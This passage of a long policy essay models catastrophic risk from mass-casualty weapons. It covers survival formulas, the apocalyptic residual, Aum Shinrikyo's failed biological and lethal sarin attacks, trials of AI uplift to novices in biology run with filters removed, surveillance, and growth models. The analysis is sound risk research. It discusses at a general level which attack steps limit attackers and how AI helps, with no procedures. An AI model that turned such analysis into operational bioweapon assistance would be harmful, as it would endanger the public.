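The medians are calculated from the yearly chances. The number of able people rises elevenfold while the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the estimates gave slightly lower ones, with the median rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. All these numbers are based on judgement, and Righetti's own range for the first of them is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a factor of 70.

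The risk would fall most if the assumption that people act independently were wrong. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If they act independently, the chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If they belong to one organisation and either all act or all hold back, it is 99 per cent. Real attackers often need partners, who may object or talk to the police, so there are fewer independent decisions than people. Imitation increases the risk, since it raises everyone's P at once. Bostrom expects more people to want to use a new weapon after somebody has used it once, because the idea would then be familiar everywhere.

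### Differences between actors and uncertainty about all of them

For a given average risk, the chance of survival is highest when everyone is equally dangerous, so allowing for differences between people makes the result worse. Suppose that ten of the 100 people each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other 90 have none. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of survival is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent instead of 37. If one person is certain to cause a disaster and the other 99 never would, the average is the same and the chance of survival is zero. With probabilities as small as Sotos's, the effect is negligible unless someone is almost certain to cause a disaster.

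Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst thinks Sotos's three values are equally likely and wants to calculate the chance of surviving 100 years with 179,765 people.

| P | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 17 per cent |
| 1 in 100 million | 84 per cent |
| Average of the three chances | 33 per cent |
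| Chance calculated from the average P | 0.1 per cent |

The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival for each of the three values of P and then average the results. Putting the average P, 0.37 in a million, into the formula wrongly gives almost no chance of survival, because the highest value accounts for nearly all of that average.

The same reasoning applies to the number of separate threats. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) consider a case where half of all civilisations survive each threat. If there are exactly three threats, one civilisation in eight survives them all. If the number is uncertain but averages three, their formula gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, because it allows a good chance that there are no threats at all. (The paper prints 80 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) Gerig and colleagues then argue that our early place in history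 should lower this chance drastically, but that step depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence.

Uncertainty about P concentrates the danger in the cases where P is high, without making the world any safer. A civilisation that survives for a long time probably had a low P from the start. This also weakens the use of Sotos's model to explain the empty sky. If even one civilisation in a thousand had a P close to zero, about one in a thousand would survive 80 medians, rather than one in 10^24.

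### The apocalyptic residual

The size of P depends mainly on the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation regardless of the consequences for themselves. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean at least 8,000 people today. The danger comes from those in the group who have the means to do it. There may be none while only nine governments have nuclear weapons, but in the "easy nukes" story everyone in the group would have the means.

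Bostrom's one in a million should not be used directly as Sotos's P, because it is the share of people who would ever use a weapon of mass destruction, while P is a chance per year. If each person has access for 30 years, a share of one in a million becomes a yearly chance of about one in 30 million. With Sotos's 179,765 people, that raises the median time until the first use from 4 years to about 116.

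How much the residual risk matters also depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom compares two technologies that five moderately skilled people could use after a year's work. Most cities would probably escape if the technology produced a bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. A disease that killed billions after one release would probably end civilisation within a few years, because one success by any group would be enough.

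Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, or ten, or thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one power of ten. If the number needed could lie within a range of four powers of ten, the chance that it lies in the interval is 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent.

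This is consistent with Sotos's formula, even though halving P doubles the median there, once we account for the number of dangerous people with access. If the expected number of such people is 0.01, the chance that there is at least one is about 1 per cent, and halving the number halves the risk. If the expected number is 10, the chance is practically 100 per cent, and halving the number only lowers it to 99.3 per cent. Reducing the number of dangerous people therefore greatly reduces the risk while access is narrow, but has very little effect once it is wide. Bostrom similarly sees value in screening the staff of a few specialised laboratories in the first years of a new technology, but not in trying to improve the motives of humanity as a whole.

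Most violent people do not belong to the residual. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East that way. The exceptions include sects that think the world must end before it can be saved, people who think human extinction would rescue nature, and lone killers who want as many victims as possible. Torres adds some negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering is the only moral aim and might conclude that a world without people would have no suffering. A world of peaceful people with many weapons could be safer than a world of psychopaths with one weapon that only a quarter of them can reach, but the peaceful world would still be exposed to accidents.

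The residual can also grow or shrink, as Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He proposes that totalitarian rule creates many of the people in it. His example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if Ćirković is even partly right, severe surveillance meant to catch dangerous people could also produce more of them.

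Nobody has good data on whether newcomers to a dangerous technology would be more or less willing to misuse it than the people who have it now, and the difference could easily change the answer by a factor of ten. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim says that most people do not want to commit terrorism because "they're busy", and that those who do rarely have the skills and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give malicious people the expertise they lack. If years of training tend to screen out malicious people, wider access would raise P as well as E, and the risk would grow faster than the number of people. Righetti's estimates are based on the opposite assumption, that people with less training are less likely to try even when they could.

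### Few strong actors and many weak ones

The danger from a group of actors depends on how likely each is to succeed as well as how many there are. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete in sequence. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step but are much rarer. As an invented example, suppose that ten states each have a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, that 100,000 individuals each have a 10 per cent chance, and that all of them try.

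| Steps needed | Expected successes by states | Expected successes by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1,000 |

With eight steps, the individuals add little to the risk despite their numbers. Removing four steps makes each state only about one and a half times as likely to succeed but each individual 10,000 times as likely, so the individuals together become a greater risk than the states. Using a more realistic spread of power, Sandberg and Nelson also found that the most likely attacker is a powerful one when many steps are needed, but that weaker actors can quickly become more likely attackers as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most.

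A gradual improvement in technology could therefore have little visible effect for years and then a large one. The effect also depends on which step becomes easier, since a tool that simplifies four easy steps may change the risk less than one that removes the single step at which nearly everyone fails.

### Whether destruction is getting cheaper

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people claim individuals can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft and computer hacking, but that none of them has shown a data series with this trend. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

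Sandberg, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, looked for the trend and did not find a strong one. An index of the theoretical lethality of weapons rises at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb. However, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. States have become far more destructive mainly because they can spend more on weapons.

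Past forecasts of terrorism also support Hanson. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior US politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a weapon of mass destruction within five or ten years. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No terrorist attack with these weapons has since killed people on the scale described in the warnings. As with the early forecasts of nuclear spread, the experts paid more attention to what was possible than to who would do it.

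Life scientists tend to be less worried. In the Swiss discussions described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most participants rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other crimes and terrorism. Some pointed out that the tools had been available for years, and that the only large-scale misuse connected with research was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

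Hanson's objection is a good answer to the claim that the danger from small groups is already rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose concern is a sudden discovery. A graph of bomb damage before 1945 would not have predicted Hiroshima, and Sandberg and Nelson's model shows how a long flat record could come before a sharp rise. Still, it is easy to imagine almost anything posing a danger that doesn't show up in the data until it arrives, and Hanson worries that governments make bad policy when they reason from extreme cases. The flat record is a reason to put the present risk low, though it is little help in predicting what a particular new technology would do.

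### Aum Shinrikyo

Attacks by real groups give some idea of how often one group has the motive, money and skill. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that an apocalypse was coming, then that only members would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

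Bleek relies mainly on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The sect spent millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The sect tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1990 and 1993 it sprayed large quantities of what it had made in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone can tell, the spraying harmed nobody. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to the material did not fall ill either.

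The sect's chemical weapons did kill people. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* describes three releases of the nerve agent sarin. The first, an attempt to assassinate a rival religious leader in March 1994, poisoned its own operators. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto in June. The third, on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killed 13 and injured more than 5,500. A rich organisation with years to prepare killed about 20 people with sarin, far fewer than many attacks with ordinary explosives have killed.

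Bleek thinks the biological programme had so many weaknesses that it would have failed even if the sect had overcome the first of them. Its members lacked practical skill in working with bacteria, a problem that has also held back state programmes. But Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Asahara instead concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

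The case supports parts of both sides' arguments. It is an example of the apocalyptic residual, and moral scruples seem to have restrained the inner circle very little. It also shows why individuals are a poor unit for counting actors. About a dozen people carried out the crimes, while thousands of ordinary members knew nothing of the plans. For Sotos's formula, the sect was therefore closer to one actor than to 10,000. The police also had a chance to stop the sect. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the underground attack.

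According to Bleek, only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon are known, Aum's and the letters of 2001. Two attempts since 1990 is about one every 18 years. If every such attempt could end civilisation, the median survival time would be about 12 years. The sender of the letters may not have wanted mass deaths, and counting only Aum raises the median to about 25 years. Two cases cannot support a precise rate, and some failed attempts are probably unknown. The difficulty of making and spreading these weapons has provided most of the protection so far, but the two known cases suggest that a lack of motive would not protect the world for long if a weapon like Bostrom's five-person disease existed.

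### How much AI has helped novices

The first large experiment on whether AI removes that difficulty found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

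The difference was four people against five, so it cannot show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. In a combined analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

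AI helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help available. This difference between computer and laboratory work fits the idea that practical skill is the harder step.

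However, the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its models are now well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill were the models' mistakes, and models from 2026 no longer make several of them. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect. In Sotos's terms, Hong and colleagues measured how little AI had added to E by the summer of 2025, and that contribution has probably risen since.

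## Choosing what to strengthen when the cause is uncertain

### A remedy for each diagnosis

Each explanation of the record suggests strengthening something different. If treaties and alliances kept nuclear weapons from spreading, governments should spend more on inspections and make their promises to allies more reliable. If luck kept false alarms and accidents from turning into war, leaders need more time to decide and fewer weapons ready to launch at short notice. If the world has been safe because few people could use such weapons, the priority is to guard the materials and the knowledge.

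Strengthening whatever caused past success is not always the best use of additional effort. Nearly every state has already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even if the treaty explains most of the record of containment, governments could gain little by extending it to more states and lose a great deal by letting it collapse. Even if luck explains only a small part of the record, a cheap improvement to a warning system could still be worth making.

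Uncertainty about the cause favours measures that work under several explanations. Suppose one measure would cut the risk by 30 per cent if governance has been the cause of containment and not at all otherwise, while another would cut it by 15 per cent whatever the cause. The first is better only for someone more than 50 per cent sure that governance has been the cause. The evidence hardly justifies that much confidence in any one explanation.

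### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless policing and global cooperation improve far beyond anything in history. He treats this as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he sees four possible ways to stabilise the world: restricting the technology, changing people's motives, catching attackers before they act, or governing globally.

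Bostrom would count stopping all technological progress as a catastrophe in its own right. Narrow limits are more promising. One could apply to enriching uranium with lasers, which could take less energy and a smaller plant and so would make a bomb easier to build. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. Laboratories could also order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of owning the machines that make it. The main drawback is slower research, including research on cures.

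Governments can also try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as disease monitoring, so that the protective ones arrive first. This gives governments more time, but it is not a lasting solution if defence remains much harder than attack.

Governments can slow the right technologies only if they know which ones are dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without seeing their colour. Ćirković thinks this makes invention look more random than it is, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance. Such a map would not need every detail, just as a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing the specifications of every part, by understanding how the parts work together. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a mechanic works on a machine that already exists. A map drawn soon after Szilard thought of the chain reaction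 would have shown the danger, but not that uranium was the material to control. A good map would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

Changing people's motives would do little about weapons that individuals can use, since one remaining attacker may be enough. It could do much more about weapons that only states can use, because only a few governments would have to change. Bostrom imagines a technology that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and notes that it would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. But nobody has a reliable way to produce that kind of trust, and the better relations between Washington and Moscow after the Cold War did not last. Changing the motives of whole populations would take something close to re-engineering human nature, and a government able to do that would itself be dangerous.

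### Surveillance and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom thinks only much stronger policing and global governance could give general protection. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output if the cost fell to about $140 a person per year.

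The apocalyptic residual would be hard to pick out of a large population. If it numbered about 8,000 people and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. It might manage this by watching for specific actions, such as assembling a bomb, but in biology the same actions can be part of research or an attack.

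The main drawback is that the same system could protect a tyrant from rebellion, or help a majority suppress any way of life it disliked. A government could build the system and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom considers this option because a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond, while the system would take years to build. But he concedes that even an idle system may make oppression more likely.

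Whether the protection is worth this danger depends mostly on two probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance this century that a small group causes a disaster with a weapon that is easy to make, and that surveillance would prevent nine out of ten such disasters. Surveillance would then lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points. If a lasting worldwide tyranny would be equally bad, the system is worth building only if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by less than 1.8 points.

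The online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against surveillance as a remedy. One commenter objected that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and does not present it as a cure-all. The essay's author replied that surveillance would probably do more harm than good even if everyone knew a dangerous invention was coming. A state that watches everyone can stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. This is a stronger objection than the loss of privacy because it concerns whether surveillance would work. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and also built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

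Ćirković's warning that oppression creates new attackers seems less serious, at least while the surveillance works. If surveillance stopped nine attempts in ten but doubled the number of people who tried, successful attacks would still fall by 80 per cent. But if the surveillance later broke down, the additional attackers would still be there.

### Global governance

Surveillance within countries does not stop governments from attacking each other, and it may make wars worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. A strong global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and inspect closely enough to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It might also keep its own arsenal in case anyone tried.

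The main drawback of a world government is that it would be a single point of failure. If a narrow interest group or people with a harmful ideology took control of it, no independent country would be left to show that another system worked better. Bostrom replies that the hypothesis supports only a few specific powers, such as preventing wars between great powers and suppressing arms races, not world government in general. But an authority strong enough to disarm the great powers could probably extend its control to other matters too.

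Effective global governance would be very hard to create. Rival states have often refused close inspections because the access needed to verify compliance can also expose military weaknesses. Bostrom notes that the superpowers could have greatly reduced the danger of the Cold War, and saved more than $10 trillion, by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A new weapon might allow much less time. Bostrom takes this as a reason to start before the danger is clear, although governments are least willing to give up power when they see no need to.

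### Why faster growth might be safer

Restricting technology could also keep the world at a dangerous stage for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model of this possibility. The paper considers extinction and equally complete and permanent losses of welfare, a much stricter standard than Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and the chance of surviving for good is:

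survival = e^(−X)

X is the hazard rate added up over all future years. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and is safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 200 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 100 years and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Stopping progress during this stage would make catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard would never fall. If there is no safe stage, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, though faster progress may bring it sooner.

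The second version gives a reason to expect a safer stage:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The other symbols are constants. α describes how fast the hazard rises with technology, and β describes how fast it falls as society consumes a smaller share.

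Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets α at 1 and β at 2. Suppose that A doubles in a society that has been consuming everything it could. If the society consumes all the gain, the hazard doubles. If it devotes all the gain to safety, x falls to a half and the hazard falls to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 of its previous level. If it consumes about 41 per cent more than before and devotes the rest to safety, the hazard stays the same.

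Poor societies accept the risk because they gain a lot from consuming more. As they grow richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* compares this to the environmental Kuznets curve, the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In the model, lasting survival is possible only if the value people get from an extra dollar falls quickly enough as they consume more. Roughly, it must fall by more than half when their consumption doubles.

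In their simulation, which starts in 1949, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today and a peak around the middle of this century. Under these assumptions, the chance of surviving for good from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years of fairly low risk. The present hazard and the date of the peak are assumptions, so these results illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

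The case for growth also depends on how much one cares about the distant future. A world that stopped growing and stayed at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another century and a 65 per cent chance of lasting about 430 years. Someone concerned mainly with the next few generations might prefer to stop. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that the world is still far below the peak in risk, in which case it is less clear that the world should speed through it. If the present hazard were only 0.01 per cent a year, a world that stopped growing would have a 65 per cent chance of lasting about 4,300 years.

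### When faster growth is more dangerous

The result changes if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than from having them, as in Bostrom's urn. For this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If policy is held fixed, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another varies with speed^(ζ − 1).

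If ζ is 1, each invention is equally dangerous however many others arrive at the same time, so doubling the speed of invention leaves the total risk unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When only new inventions are dangerous, stopping completely is safest. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, replies that if any risky technology already exists, stopping is not perfectly safe, and the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

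The model also assumes that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of development. They therefore agree with Bostrom about slowing particular technologies and disagree only with a general slowdown.

Their most doubtful assumption is that policy responds well as the danger grows. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and faster technological progress makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. Arms control looks uncomfortably similar to this example. Governments have discussed verification for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than thirty years, while biology has changed enormously.

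### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier, 2020 version of the model, in which consumption drives the risk. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that Thorstad argues the most worrying dangers come from technology. Bioterrorism becomes easier as people get better at making and spreading biological materials, and buying fewer cars would not make it harder. The model therefore gives no strong reason to expect these dangers to fall as people grow rich enough to consume less than they could.

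Thorstad also doubts that more safety work is always enough. Present technology can do little about a large asteroid, and technology that could deflect one might also be used in mining and war, which could make an impact more likely. Governments may also respond less well than the model assumes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism, and the hazard in that model does rise directly with technology. That answers Thorstad's first point but not the others. The newer model requires β to be larger than α, so a society can always reduce the danger by devoting its additional capacity to safety. Thorstad uses his asteroid example to question this assumption. Even in the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner accepted that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the risk grew fast enough with the size of the economy. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of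 that version, concluded that it should not change readers' views much.

Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, gave another reason to expect a safer future. A civilisation that had discovered almost everything it could would face few surprises and could build defences against the dangers it knew. Dai guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some threat had no affordable defence. The argument holds even if wealth does not make people more cautious, but the world would first have to survive making those discoveries.

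The history of nuclear weapons only weakly supports the idea that greater wealth leads to greater safety. Arsenals have shrunk greatly since 1986, but the end of the Cold War explains that better than rising incomes do. Wealth can also pay for more weapons, and China is expanding its arsenal as it grows richer. The United States is much richer than when it signed SALT I, yet it has let its last treaty limits with Russia expire.

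### What a larger population changes

A larger population has more inventors as well as more possible attackers. In *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, Kuruc (2023) assumes, as standard growth models do, that technology depends on how many people have worked on it and for how long. Suppose a new technology takes 100,000 person-years to reach. A population of 100 reaches it in 1,000 years, and a population of 500 in 200 years. The same number of lives come before the invention in both cases, so the larger population mainly makes the same history happen sooner.

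Suppose the new technology gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending civilisation. The risk is about 0.1 per cent a year with 100 people and 0.5 per cent with 500. In both cases, about 100,000 more person-years pass on average before the disaster. The survival formula gives the same result because it depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A larger population raises the annual risk but does not change the chance that a given number of lives will be lived.

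Someone who wants civilisation to last until a certain date therefore has a reason to prefer a smaller population, but someone who counts lives does not. A danger from outside favours a larger population. If an asteroid were due in year 500, a population of 500 would have lived 250,000 person-years by then, and a population of 100 only 50,000.

The result in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) requires risk to rise in proportion to population, which Kuruc describes as true only to a first approximation. Treaties are a likely exception, because negotiations take years however many people there are. If a larger population speeds up history, governments have less time to agree on limits before the next weapon is developed.

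### What halving the danger is worth

In Sotos's formula, halving either the number of people with access (E) or each person's yearly chance of triggering a disaster (P) doubles the median survival time. If the median were 39 years, a licensing system that halved E would raise it to 78, and so would a safeguard that halved P.

That is true only if E then stays constant. At 2 per cent growth a year, the number of actors doubles in 35 years, and the yearly risk returns to where it started. The table includes this growth and adds a third option, which leaves the starting values of E and P unchanged but slows the growth in access from 2 to 1 per cent a year.

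| Median at today's level of access | No new measure | Halve E or P once | Slow the growth to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 years | 29 years | 47 years | 33 years |
| 600 years | 128 years | 161 years | 195 years |

The single halving works immediately, so it is better if the danger is already high. If the danger is low, slowing the growth is better because the benefit has longer to build up. For a weapon that nobody can make yet, this favors acting on whatever would spread access, such as cheaper equipment, over screening the few people who are close to having that access.

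### Measures that suit several explanations

The table shows how four measures would fare under the three main explanations of the record.

| Measure | If governance did the work | If luck did | If small numbers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding nuclear material | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Detecting disease outbreaks early | Some help | Helps | Helps |
| Longer decision times | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
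| Guarantees to allies backed by more nuclear weapons on alert | Helps | Harms | Little effect |

Guarding plutonium and enriched uranium keeps small groups from skipping the hardest step in making a bomb by stealing the material. It also requires accurate records, which make inspectors' work easier. It does not prevent false alarms, but it does not make them more likely either.

Early detection of disease is useful whether an outbreak began with a state, a lone attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal, so governments do not have to decide which cause is most likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater, which reduces the danger from many experiments. Wastewater monitoring also needs no access to a rival's military sites, so it largely avoids the transparency–security trade-off.

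Longer decision times would give superiors a chance to correct an officer's mistake. They are easiest to adopt for a country whose weapons would survive a first strike, because it does not have to launch quickly. The risk is that a country that puts its weapons back on alert in a crisis may seem to be preparing an attack.

Nuclear guarantees are the clearest case of a measure that helps under one explanation and harms under another. Suppose a guarantee keeps three allies from building nuclear weapons, and each ally that built them would have added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose the extra weapons kept on alert to back the guarantee add 0.1 points through accidents and false alarms. The guarantee then lowers the risk by 0.05 points overall, but it raises the risk by 0.1 points if the allies would never have built nuclear weapons anyway.

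A guarantee can also rest on conventional troops, as West Germany's partly did on the large American force stationed there. Keeping troops abroad is expensive, and they could still be drawn into a war, but they can reassure an ally without putting more nuclear weapons on alert, where a false alarm could lead to a launch.
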